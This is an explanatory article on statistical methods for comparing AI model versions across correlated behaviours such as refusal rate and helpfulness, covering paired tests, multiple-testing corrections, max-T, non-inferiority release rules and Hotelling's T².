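# Joint and separate statistical tests of correlated AI behaviours

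## What is being compared when a model's behaviours are measured together

When an evaluator measures several of an AI model's behaviours at once, joint and separate statistical tests are two ways to decide whether its behaviour has changed. For example, after a developer updates a language model, the new version may refuse more requests than the old one, and its answers may also get shorter or less useful. Often one underlying change causes several of these differences. An evaluator who tests each behaviour alone can draw the opposite conclusion from the same data as one who tests them together.

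The comparison uses a set of metrics. A metric is a number computed from a model's responses that represents one behaviour. For example, the share of benign prompts that a model refuses measures over-refusal. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) lists several over-refusal benchmarks, including XSTest and OKTest, which contain safe prompts that look risky, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program would. The opposite failure is harmful compliance, which means answering a request that the model should have refused.

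### Differences, errors and p-values

The simplest comparison gives both models the same prompts and subtracts the old model's score from the new model's score on each prompt. The result is a paired difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working from these prompt-by-prompt differences and not from the two overall averages, because models tend to agree on which questions are easy and which are hard, and the subtraction cancels what they share. If $\bar d$ is the average of $n$ paired differences and $s_d$ is their standard deviation (their typical spread), then

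$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad z = \frac{\bar d}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

The standard error (SE) is the typical gap between the average over a sample of prompts and the average over all the prompts that could have been sampled. The standardised difference $z$ is the change divided by the SE, so changes in a helpfulness score out of five and a refusal rate in per cent can be compared on the same scale.

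Pairing takes almost no extra effort and makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. For a model that solves about half of them, a gap must reach 11 percentage points to be statistically significant in an unpaired analysis and 8 in a paired one. If the paired analysis also averages repeated answers to each problem, a gap of only 2 to 4 points is enough.

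To judge how surprising a given $z$ is, the evaluator starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the true average difference is zero, and computes a p-value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis, were correct. With more than about a hundred prompts, a $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, the usual cut-off for calling a change significant.

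People often misread p-values, and Greenland and colleagues list 25 misinterpretations of them and of related quantities. A p-value of 0.01, for example, does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true. A p-value of 0.40 for harmful compliance does not show that harmful compliance did not change, since a test with a small sample can produce a large p-value even when the change is large.

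A false positive is a claim of change where none exists. If the evaluator fixes the cut-off in advance, it limits how often false positives occur. Power is the probability that a test detects a real change. Navarro and Foxcroft, in their statistics textbook, treat control of false positives as the most important principle in designing a test. An evaluator looking for dangerous regressions might reasonably dispute that ranking, because missing a rise in harmful compliance can do more harm than a false alarm.

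### Two cases with the same correlation

In an invented example, an old and a new model answer the same 400 prompts, all harmless but borderline in wording. A judge scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and marks whether it is a refusal. This set-up is ordinary. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a training method in which a reward model (a network that rates answers) scores the helpfulness of replies to harmless prompts and GPT-5-mini checks the same replies for refusals.

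Refusal and helpfulness metrics are linked because a refusal contains little help. When a model switches from answering a prompt to refusing it, its helpfulness score usually falls too. Some evaluations build this link into the scoring. One part of *RefusalBench* (2025) gives a quality score of 0 when the model wrongly refuses an answerable question. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) derives one metric from the other, counting a response to a benign instruction as an over-refusal when the judge rates its unhelpfulness at 4 or 5 out of 5.

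Covariance puts a number on such a link. For each prompt, take how far the helpfulness difference lies from its average, multiply by how far the refusal difference lies from its own average, and average the products. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. In the example it is −0.8. Because both averages come from the same prompts, their errors inherit this correlation: with $d_H$ for the helpfulness difference and $d_R$ for the refusal difference,

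$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar d_H, \bar d_R) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(d_H, d_R)}{n},$$

the variances shrink by the same factor $n$, and the ratio stays at −0.8 however many prompts the evaluator adds. This is the sampling correlation. If the draw happens to include too many prompts that the new model refuses, the estimated rise in refusals comes out too high and the estimated change in helpfulness too low, both at once.

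In case A, the new model refuses 33 prompts that the old one answered and answers 17 that the old one refused. That is a net 16 extra refusals in 400, or 4 percentage points. The paired refusal differences have a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the standard error is 0.35/20, or 0.0175, and $z$ is +2.3. Average helpfulness falls by a tenth of a point, with a standard deviation of 0.87 and a $z$ of −2.3. This is the usual pattern, in which refusals rise and helpfulness falls.

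The changes in Case B are smaller, but their combination is more unusual. Refusals rise by about 2 percentage points, yet helpfulness also rises by about 0.05 of a point. This requires the new model's other answers to improve enough to more than offset the extra refusals.

| | Helpfulness $z$ | Refusal $z$ | Sampling correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | −2.3 | +2.3 | −0.8 |
| Case B | +1.2 | +1.2 | −0.8 |

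### Prompts, answers, training runs and models

A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if the sample were drawn again. The sampling unit is whatever the analysis treats as randomly drawn, which in cases A and B is the prompt. The two models are fixed, but another 400 prompts of the same kind would have given slightly different averages. Miller makes this assumption explicit by imagining the questions as draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population". The US standards agency NIST, announcing its publication AI 800-3 in *New Report* (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the set, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

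An evaluator who cares only about those 400 prompts still faces variability in the models' answers, since a language model can answer a prompt once and refuse it the next time. Wang calls this prediction noise, calls the variability from which questions are sampled data noise, and uses the fact that the two variances add up to the total. Prediction noise was typically the larger part in paired comparisons, though all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and refusals may behave differently. The −0.8 can reflect both kinds of variability. Prompts that sound more dangerous get more refusals and less help, and among repeated answers to the same prompt, those that are refusals are also unhelpful.

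Training is random as well. A seed, the number that starts the random choices in training, can determine the initial weights and the order of the data, so the same recipe with a new seed produces a slightly different model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a small Llama model, trained further on the same data with the same settings, ended with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between training runs was roughly twice the usually quoted sampling variance. If the same ratio held for the refusal difference in case A, the total variance would triple, the standard error would grow by a factor of √3, and the $z$ of 2.3 would shrink to about 1.3. The smaller $z$ is the right one for a claim about the training recipe, while 2.3 still applies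 to the claim that this particular new model refuses more than this particular old one.

Some metrics also vary more between seeds than others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for three matched recipes on Qwen3-8B, an open model. The largest gap between seeds was 0.080 for over-refusal on XSTest and 0.023 for the rate of unsafe responses to harmful prompts. Two seeds are far too few to estimate how the metrics correlate across runs. There is also no reason to expect a correlation of −0.8. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) often found low correlations between different stress tests across runs of earlier systems.

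Adding more prompts does not reliably average out this kind of variation. Wang points out that randomness in generating answers affects each question separately, while a training seed changes the model and so can shift many answers together. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of seeds for an image classifier whose test accuracy differed by more than one percentage point. After longer training, however, runs that did well on one part of the test data hardly did better than average on another, so some of the gap between two runs can be specific to the test items used.

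An analyst can also treat whole models as the sample, for example by collecting scores for a hundred models from different developers and correlating two metrics across them. This correlation describes how behaviours go together in that population, but it cannot be used to estimate the errors in a comparison of two of those models.

### When the metrics come from different prompts

Many safety suites measure helpfulness on benign prompts and refusal on harmful ones. If the evaluator draws the two sets of prompts independently, the sampling errors in the two measurements are uncorrelated for any two fixed models. This holds even when the behaviours correlate strongly across models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports an across-model correlation of −0.67 to −0.77 between refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones.

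Medical statisticians met the same situation in studies of diagnostic tests. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Jackson, Riley and White (2011), in *Multivariate meta-analysis*, explain that the two estimates are independent within a study because they come from different people. Across studies, however, they are likely to be negatively correlated, because studies with a laxer criterion for a positive result have higher sensitivity and lower specificity. A model's threshold for refusing is comparable to that criterion. *Multivariate meta-analysis using individual participant data* attributes within-study correlation to the same individuals contributing data to both outcomes, and between-study correlation to differences between studies that alter the true effects. The distinction applies almost unchanged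 to AI behaviours, with prompts in place of individuals and models in place of studies.

The sampling unit still decides the matter. Write the estimated change on metric $j$ as $\hat d_j = \delta_j + u_j + e_j$, where $\delta_j$ is the average effect of the new recipe, $u_j$ is the deviation due to the particular training runs, and $e_j$ is the error from the prompts and answers. If the run deviations are uncorrelated with the prompt errors, then

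$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat d_1, \hat d_2) = \mathrm{Cov}(u_1, u_2) + \mathrm{Cov}(e_1, e_2).$$

Using separate prompt sets removes the second term but not the first. A seed that produces a stricter model can raise refusals on harmful prompts and lower helpfulness on benign ones, whatever prompts the evaluator picks. For two fixed models, only the second term counts. It is therefore a mistake to use a correlation of −0.7 from a leaderboard in a joint test of two fixed models on separate prompts, and the test's output will not reveal the mistake.

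Matched prompts are an exception. If a benchmark pairs each harmful request with a matching harmless one, the pair becomes the sampling unit, and the errors in the two metrics can correlate again.

### Four approaches

Separate tests run one significance test per metric, with or without a correction for their number, and answer the question of which behaviours changed.

A joint test checks whether the data contradict the single null hypothesis that no metric in the set has changed. The standard version is Hotelling's T², which extends the t test to several metrics. Statisticians also call this an omnibus test, but in the evaluation literature that term can also refer to a test across several models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), for example, applies an omnibus test to several models on one evaluation to find out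 whether any of them differ. When two models are compared on several metrics, the test covers a set of behaviours rather than a set of models.

Evaluators can instead merge the evidence, either by adding the metrics into a composite score with chosen weights or by combining their p-values. A composite score shows whether the model got better or worse overall, as judged by whoever picked the weights. Combining p-values is closer to the joint test, which checks whether anything changed.

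The remaining approach compares whole outputs instead of chosen metrics. It tests whether the two models' responses to the same prompts could have come from one distribution. If the test finds a difference, the cause can be a new safety problem or only a formatting change, such as more bullet points.

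## Testing each metric separately

The best argument for separate tests is that people usually want to know about specific behaviours. Whether harmful compliance went up, for example, is a question about one metric and one direction, and the answer often determines a decision such as whether to hold back a release. A separate test estimates the size and direction of the change in that metric, with a confidence interval (the range of changes that the data do not contradict at the chosen level). If the result is significant, readers can tell which behaviour changed and whether it got better or worse.

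Separate tests are also easy to run because they need no estimate of how the metrics correlate. They work even when the metrics have different scales and samples, such as a refusal rate on 400 benign prompts and a judge's score on 1,000 harmful ones. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how the streaming company Spotify decides whether to ship a product change after an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions. They base the decision on individual tests with a very simple correction, so that experimenters can look at the result and interval for each metric. They acknowledge that other procedures often have more power.

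The drawback is that every additional test is another opportunity for a false positive.

### How false positives accumulate

Suppose an update changed nothing and the evaluator tests $m$ metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^m .$$

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false claim among a stated set, or family, of tests. If the tests are independent, each uses a 5% significance level, and there are no real effects, this rate is 9.75% for two metrics and 40% for ten.

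Correlation between metrics lowers the chance of at least one false positive. If two metrics are perfectly correlated, both tests give false positives on the same samples, so the rate stays at 5%. Rates for intermediate correlations are easy to calculate for z-tests in which every pair of metrics has the same correlation. The table also includes the Bonferroni correction, which the next part explains.

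| Chance of at least one false positive | Independent | Correlation 0.8 | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metrics, no correction | 9.75% | 7.8% | 5% |
| 10 metrics, no correction | 40% | 17% | 5% |
| 2 metrics, Bonferroni | 4.9% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 10 metrics, Bonferroni | 4.9% | 2.3% | 0.5% |

For two metrics, the sign of the correlation does not matter, because a two-sided test treats a large rise and a large fall the same way. The 7.8% therefore applies to helpfulness and refusal in the running example, where the sampling correlation is −0.8. Even a correlation this strong removes less than half of the excess over 5%.

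### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with ten metrics each p-value must fall below 0.005 instead of 0.05. The chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the separate chances, which is at most ten times 0.005, or 0.05. This limit holds however the metrics correlate, as long as the individual p-values are valid. But the correction becomes far too strict when the metrics are strongly correlated, as the bottom row of the table shows.

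Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and always allows at least as many claims. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the significance level and $m$ is the number of metrics. If it is no larger than $\alpha/m$, the evaluator compares the second with $\alpha/(m-1)$, the third with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The evaluator makes no claim about that metric or the remaining ones.

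Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false claim at or below $\alpha$, even though its threshold loosens as claims accumulate. Suppose $m_0$ of the metrics did not change, and consider the first of these that the procedure flags. None of the $m_0$ has been flagged before, so at least $m_0$ metrics remain and the threshold is at most $\alpha/m_0$. A false claim therefore requires at least one of the $m_0$ p-values to fall below $\alpha/m_0$, and by the Bonferroni argument the chance of that is at most $\alpha$. Holm's procedure is a shortcut for closed testing, a more general scheme that allows a claim about one metric only after rejecting every joint null hypothesis that includes that metric.

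The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead aims to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among all claims made. The evaluator again sorts the p-values but compares the one at rank $k$ with $k\alpha/m$. The evaluator then finds the largest rank at which the p-value is below its threshold and flags that metric and every metric with a smaller p-value, including any that missed their own thresholds.

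In an invented example, an evaluator tests ten metrics. Four of them have p-values above 0.1, and the other six are as follows.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0054 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
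| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Without correction, the evaluator would report six changes. Bonferroni leaves one, Holm leaves two, and Benjamini–Hochberg leaves five. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps every metric up to the highest rank whose p-value is within its threshold. That is rank 5, where the p-value of 0.024 is below the threshold of 0.025, so the metric at rank 3 is kept even though its p-value of 0.016 is above its own threshold of 0.015.

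Holm's method is no better than Bonferroni's for an evaluator who only wants to know whether any metric changed. Its advantage is in detecting further changes after the first. Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler (2019), in *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons*, simulated clinical trials with two to four outcomes and found that the two methods have the same chance of detecting at least one effect, since both compare the smallest p-value to the same threshold.

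The choice between Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg matters most when many effects are close to the significance threshold. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested how uniform models' answers are in 299 combinations of model and language. On its main metric, 271 combinations remained significant under Holm and 280 under Benjamini–Hochberg, but on one of its alternative metrics the counts were 217 and 258.

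Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad scan, where a few false leads do little harm because somebody will check each one, but it is a poor choice for deciding whether a safety metric has changed. Suppose an evaluator tests ten metrics, including harmful compliance, and it is unclear whether any of them has changed. The smallest p-value must be below 0.005 under either Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg. If the evaluator adds ten formatting metrics, such as answer length and number of bullet points, and all ten clearly change, the threshold for the smallest of the original p-values stays at 0.005 under Holm but rises to 0.0275 under Benjamini–Hochberg, even though the evidence about harmful compliance is the same. The original proof of Benjamini–Hochberg also assumes independent tests. Statisticians have extended it to certain kinds of positive dependence, but not to every pattern of correlation.

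### The two cases

In case A, helpfulness falls with a $z$ of −2.3 and refusals rise with a $z$ of +2.3. Each p-value is 0.021. The Bonferroni threshold for two metrics is 0.025, so both changes are significant.

Evaluators often report corrected results as adjusted p-values, which they can compare directly with 0.05. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by $m$, the next by $m-1$ and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. In case A both p-values are 0.0214 before rounding, so the first adjusted value is 0.043, and the second rises from 0.021 to 0.043. The evaluator can report that the new model refuses more and helps less, with each direction established at a family-wise error rate of 5%.

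In case B each $z$ is +1.2 and each p-value is 0.23, so the evaluator finds no significant difference. A multiple-testing correction cannot help, because it can only raise p-values. Each separate test uses only one column of differences. The calculation leaves out the correlation of −0.8, so it cannot account for how unusual it is for refusals and helpfulness to rise together.

### The max-T test

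The Bonferroni correction is too strict for correlated metrics because it allows for the worst case, where each metric's false positives fall on different samples. When metrics correlate, many false positives coincide. The max-T test uses the data to estimate how often they coincide and sets the cut-off accordingly. It still tests each metric separately and gives a result and direction for each.

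For two models that answered the same prompts, the procedure works as follows.

1. Write one row per prompt, containing that prompt's paired difference on every metric. Compute the standardised difference $t_j$ for each metric $j$.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt. On heads, swap the labels "old model" and "new model", which reverses the sign of every number in that row.
3. Recompute all the $t_j$ from the relabelled rows and record only the largest, ignoring its sign.
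4. Repeat the coin tosses several thousand times.
5. For each metric, count how many of the recorded maxima are at least as large as its real $|t_j|$. With $B$ relabellings, the adjusted p-value is (count + 1)/($B$ + 1).

If the update made no difference on any prompt, the labels are arbitrary, and the real data are one of many equally likely relabellings. The largest statistic across the metrics then has only about a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile of the maxima recorded from the relabellings. A false claim is made only if some metric's statistic exceeds this cut-off, in which case the largest statistic does too. Using the same cut-off for every metric therefore limits the chance of making any false claim, the family-wise error rate, to about 5%.

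Swapping whole rows preserves the correlation between metrics. If the old model answered a prompt well and the new model refused it, the row might contain +1 for refusal and −3 for helpfulness. After a swap the row contains −1 and +3, and the product is still −3, so every relabelled data set keeps the tendency of refusals and unhelpfulness to go together. If the evaluator tossed a separate coin for each metric, that tendency would vanish and the cut-off would be the one for independent metrics. If each model answered a prompt several times, the evaluator should average those answers first, because the prompt is the sampling unit.

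For two metrics with a correlation of −0.8, the max-T cut-off is about 2.15, compared with 2.24 for Bonferroni and 1.96 without correction. The adjusted p-value in case A falls from 0.043 to about 0.035, a small gain that does not change the verdict. The gain is more useful with ten metrics that all correlate at 0.8. The cut-off is then about 2.52 for max-T and 2.81 for Bonferroni, and the chance of detecting a real change with an expected $z$ of 2.8 is 61% instead of 50%. For uncorrelated metrics, the max-T cut-off is practically the same as Bonferroni's. That is also the correct cut-off for two fixed models when the metrics come from separate prompt sets.

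The label-swapping argument requires the two models to behave alike on each prompt, which is a stronger condition than a zero average difference. An update that made some answers much better and others slightly worse could leave the average unchanged and still violate this condition. With hundreds of prompts, dividing the average difference by its standard error makes the test approximately valid for averages too, but with a few dozen it may not.

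Missing scores can also be a problem. Vickerstaff and colleagues tested step-down minP, a close relative of max-T that resamples patients within each arm of a trial and uses the smallest p-value instead of the largest statistic. It performed well on complete data but lost power when outcomes were missing, because it dropped every patient without a full set of outcomes. An evaluation has the same problem if the judge sometimes returns no helpfulness score for a refusal. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that, with small samples, a bootstrap version of max-T brought no gain over a simple correction that ignores correlation.

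### Corrections across models

Much of the recent work on multiple testing in language-model evaluation concerns a different family of tests: comparisons of many models on one metric, usually accuracy.

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and ran all six pairwise tests at the 5% level. At least one test found a false difference in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations. Six independent tests would have given 26.5%. The rate is lower because the comparisons share models, so A's luck with the questions affects both A against B and A against C. A Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2%. On real answers from six small open models to 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards.

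*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that runs such tests on tables of results, with a choice of Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The demonstration uses published scores of nine models on MMLU, an older knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including a gap of 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A rough calculation from the published accuracies puts all three p-values below 0.05 before correction, so these gaps would have counted as significant without it.

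In that example, the three gaps that failed all have the same adjusted p-value, 0.065, because an adjusted value in Holm's procedure cannot be lower than those before it. The five significant gaps all have an adjusted value of 0.0036, which is 36 times 0.0001. This is probably the smallest value the procedure could produce, since a permutation test with 9,999 relabellings cannot return a p-value below 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who plans to multiply p-values by a large number needs correspondingly many relabellings.

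The data behind the MMLU example are weaker than the method because only overall accuracies were public. Chandrahas therefore reconstructed lists of right and wrong answers that matched those accuracies and used an unpaired test. Chandrahas argues that a paired analysis would find fewer non-significant gaps. That is likely, since pairing usually makes a comparison more precise, but nobody can check it without the individual answers.

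Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, use max-T to compare 15 open models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, under two ways of prompting, which makes 210 comparisons. They estimate the correlations between the 210 differences and draw random values with the same correlations, instead of relabelling. The resulting cut-off is 3.513, against 3.675 for Bonferroni. Bonferroni would give 3.513 for about 113 tests, so the overlap between comparisons cuts the effective number of tests by nearly half. With the lower cut-off, a given gap can reach significance with about 9% fewer questions.

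They then checked the error rate by randomly reassigning the models' complete rows of scores to model names, separately for each question. This makes all models equal but keeps the correlations between scores. They did this 200 times on each of four benchmarks. At least one false difference appeared in 5.0% to 7.0% of the shuffled data sets, which is compatible with the intended 5% given only 200 shuffles. *Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) similarly controls the family-wise error rate over many pairs of models and subject areas for human preference data.

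All of these corrections adjust for comparing several models, not for testing several metrics. The same formulas can be applied to a set of behaviours, but the resulting numbers would not be the same because the correlations arise differently. Two comparisons are correlated because they share a model, whereas refusal and helpfulness are correlated because they describe the same answer. The drop from 26.5% to 19.2% therefore does not show how far the false-positive rate would fall for two models and six behaviours.

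*PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the performance of the code they write, corrects across metrics only when testing whether the models differ at all. It applies Holm's procedure to three such tests, one for each metric in a competition. For pairwise comparisons, it corrects within each metric separately, treating the 78 pairs as a family. Each family has a 5% error rate, so the chance of at least one false pairwise claim in a competition could be as high as 15%. Separate correction is legitimate if readers take each ranking on its own, but misleading if they search all three for the most interesting difference.

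Evaluators should at least state which tests make up the family. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), an audit of bias in language models, states that it does not correct jointly across its nine domains, its models and its metrics, and therefore treats patterns across domains as descriptive. This is weaker than a correction, but it lets readers count the tests and discount the claims accordingly.

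### Release rules and non-inferiority

So far, the consequence of an error has been a wrong statement in a report. When a developer uses the tests to decide whether to release a model, the right correction for multiple testing depends on the decision rule, and the usual correction can do harm.

A developer might block a release only if some metric has worsened significantly. With ten independent metrics and no correction, a harmless update has a 40% chance of showing at least one significant change, and some of those changes will look like regressions and block the release. A Bonferroni correction reduces these false alarms but makes real regressions harder to detect. A regression that an uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time has only a 50% chance of detection at the stricter threshold. The developer therefore ships more bad models, which is worse than having more false alarms if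 the metric is harmful compliance.

The rule has a more serious fault that correction does not fix. Small evaluations find few significant regressions, so a developer can ship more easily by testing less. In case B, refusals rose by about 2 percentage points with a $z$ of 1.2. The standard error is therefore about 1.7 points, and the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the true rise is about 4.7 points.

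A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator fixes in advance a margin $\varepsilon_j$, the largest worsening of metric $j$ that would be acceptable. With every metric oriented so that higher is better, the null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by at least the margin:

$$H_{0,j}: \delta_j \le -\varepsilon_j, \qquad \text{pass if } \frac{\bar d_j + \varepsilon_j}{\mathrm{SE}_j} > 1.645 .$$

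The value 1.645 is the one-sided 5% cut-off. With a margin of 3 points, the refusal metric in case B scores (−2 + 3)/1.7, or about 0.6, so it fails. The developer must collect more data or improve the model for it to pass.

If a model ships only when it passes every non-inferiority test, the tests need no correction for false positives. The error to avoid is releasing a model that is worse by at least the margin on one or more metrics. Such a model would have to pass the test on a metric where it is that much worse, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Having to pass the other tests as well can only lower the chance. Dividing the significance level by ten is therefore unnecessary and would make good models harder to release.

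Requiring a model to pass every test can reject good models. If each of ten independent tests has 80% power, an acceptable model passes all of them with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. For an 80% chance of passing all ten, each test needs about 98% power.

If refusals have not really changed, a single test with a 3-point margin and the spread of refusal differences from case A needs about 840 prompts for 80% power and about 1,860 for 98% power.

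Schultzberg and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general framework. They distinguish success metrics, which the change should improve, from guardrail metrics, which must not deteriorate by more than a margin. Under their basic rule, a change ships if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test. Because a useless change could pass any of the $S$ success tests by chance, each of these tests gets a significance level of $\alpha/S$. Each guardrail test uses the full $\alpha$. A good change could also fail one of the required tests by chance, so the framework corrects $\beta$, the acceptable probability of missing a good change. With $G$ guardrails, the miss rate of each test must be at most $\beta/(G+1)$. For five guardrails and a $\beta$ of 20%, each test needs a power of 96.7%.

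Spotify's full rule also requires that no metric be significantly worse and that no check on the experiment's quality fail. Testing a guardrail for both non-inferiority and deterioration is useful because, with a large sample and a generous margin, a metric can pass the non-inferiority test and still be significantly worse. For example, a language model that refuses 2 percentage points more often, with very little uncertainty, passes a 5-point margin. The deterioration test detects this increase and protects against overly wide margins.

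Their simulations show how much the choice of correction matters. They used five success metrics, five guardrails and four further checks, with a target power of 80%. When a change was truly good and the metrics were independent, the full rule shipped it in 25.5% of runs without any correction. The usual correction, dividing the significance level by the number of tests, raised this only to 32.3%. Their corrections raised it to 85.9%. When all the success and guardrail metrics correlated at 0.99, the figures were 61.8%, 75.6% and 95.2%, in the same order.

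Correlation therefore raises the chance that all the tests pass, as long as the metrics are positively correlated when each is scored so that higher is better. In the running example, the correlation between helpfulness and refusal is −0.8, but less refusal is better, so reversing the sign of the refusal metric makes the correlation +0.8. Two non-inferiority tests with 80% power each then both pass about 73% of the time, compared with 64% if they were independent. Correlation doesn't provide this gain for over-refusal on benign prompts and harmful compliance on harmful ones when the prompt sets are separate.

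The simulated data were normally distributed with known variances, which makes them easier to test than refusal rates near zero or scores from an unreliable judge. The rule still holds for such data, provided each individual test keeps its stated error rate. However, the 5% limit on false ships applies to only one candidate model. A developer who submits 20 unacceptable candidates, each exactly at the margin on one metric and each tested on fresh prompts, has up to a 64% chance that at least one passes.

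## Testing all metrics at once

Advocates of joint testing point out that one joint test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive whether it covers two metrics or twenty, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. They also argue that a joint test pools evidence. If six metrics each move a little, no separate test may reach significance, but the six movements together can be very unlikely to arise by chance. Yıldız and Alpaydın (2014), in *Multivariate Comparison of Classification Algorithms*, conclude from this that the joint test is more powerful and that researchers should prefer it.

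The joint test's single error rate covers only the claim that at least one metric changed. If the evaluator then runs uncorrected separate tests to find which metrics changed, false positives accumulate as before, so this step needs its own error control.

### From the paired t test to Hotelling's T²

For one metric, the squared paired t statistic is

$$t^2 = \frac{n\bar d^2}{s_d^2} = n\,\bar d\,(s_d^2)^{-1}\,\bar d .$$

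With $m$ metrics, each prompt supplies a row of $m$ paired differences. The average difference becomes a list of $m$ averages, $\bar{\mathbf d}$, and the variance becomes a covariance matrix $S$, a square table with each metric's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of metrics elsewhere. Hotelling's T² has the same form as the squared t statistic:

$$T^2 = n\,\bar{\mathbf d}'\,S^{-1}\,\bar{\mathbf d} .$$

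Here $\bar{\mathbf d}'$ is the list of averages written as a row, and multiplying by the inverse matrix $S^{-1}$ replaces dividing by the variance. With one metric, T² equals $t^2$. The teaching notes *Hotelling's T2 Test for a Paired Design* explain that pairing has the same benefit as in the ordinary t test.

If nothing has changed and the differences follow a normal distribution, then

$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}\,T^2 \sim F_{m,\,n-m},$$

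where $F_{m,\,n-m}$ is a standard reference distribution with $m$ and $n-m$ degrees of freedom. With hundreds of prompts and few metrics, the evaluator can instead compare T² directly with the chi-square distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom, which describes the sum of $m$ squared independent standard normal values. For two metrics, the 5% cut-off is 5.99. The exact F cut-off for 400 prompts is 6.05, so the approximation costs little. It is less safe with few prompts, because the evaluator has to estimate every entry of $S$ from the same data.

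For two metrics with standardised differences $z_1$ and $z_2$ and sampling correlation $\rho$, the large-sample form is

$$T^2 \approx \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Suppose an evaluator computes a weighted sum of the metrics for each prompt and runs an ordinary paired t test on it. T² is the largest $t^2$ that any choice of weights can produce, and the weights that produce it are proportional to $S^{-1}\bar{\mathbf d}$. The joint test is therefore equivalent to testing the weighted sum that separates the two models most. Its cut-off has to allow for that choice of weights, which is why it is 5.99 for two metrics instead of the 3.84 (1.96²) used for one. If the evaluator found the best weights and then applied the 3.84 cut-off to the same data, the false-positive rate would be about 15% with two metrics and 95% with ten.

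Yıldız and Alpaydın come close to this mistake in one example. They derive a new performance measure from the results of three classification algorithms, choosing the weights that best separate the algorithms, and report that an ordinary test on this measure finds a significant difference between every pair. The weights describe well how the algorithms differ, but the test would need fresh data or a stricter cut-off.

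Because the search covers every weighted sum, T² does not depend on how the evaluator expresses the metrics. It stays the same if the evaluator switches refusals from shares to percentages or replaces helpfulness with helpfulness minus refusals. In a paper for the Second Berkeley Symposium, Hotelling stressed this invariance under linear transformations and extended the idea to a wider class of tests.

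Invariance is useful when one metric is redundant. Suppose a judge estimates the probability that each answer is a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal. The three probabilities always sum to 1, so any one of them follows from the other two, and $S$ has no inverse. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) compares a model's action probabilities on the same data before and after a transformation. These also sum to 1, so the paper drops one of the $K$ probabilities and compares T² with a chi-square distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. Because T² is invariant, its value is the same whichever probability is dropped.

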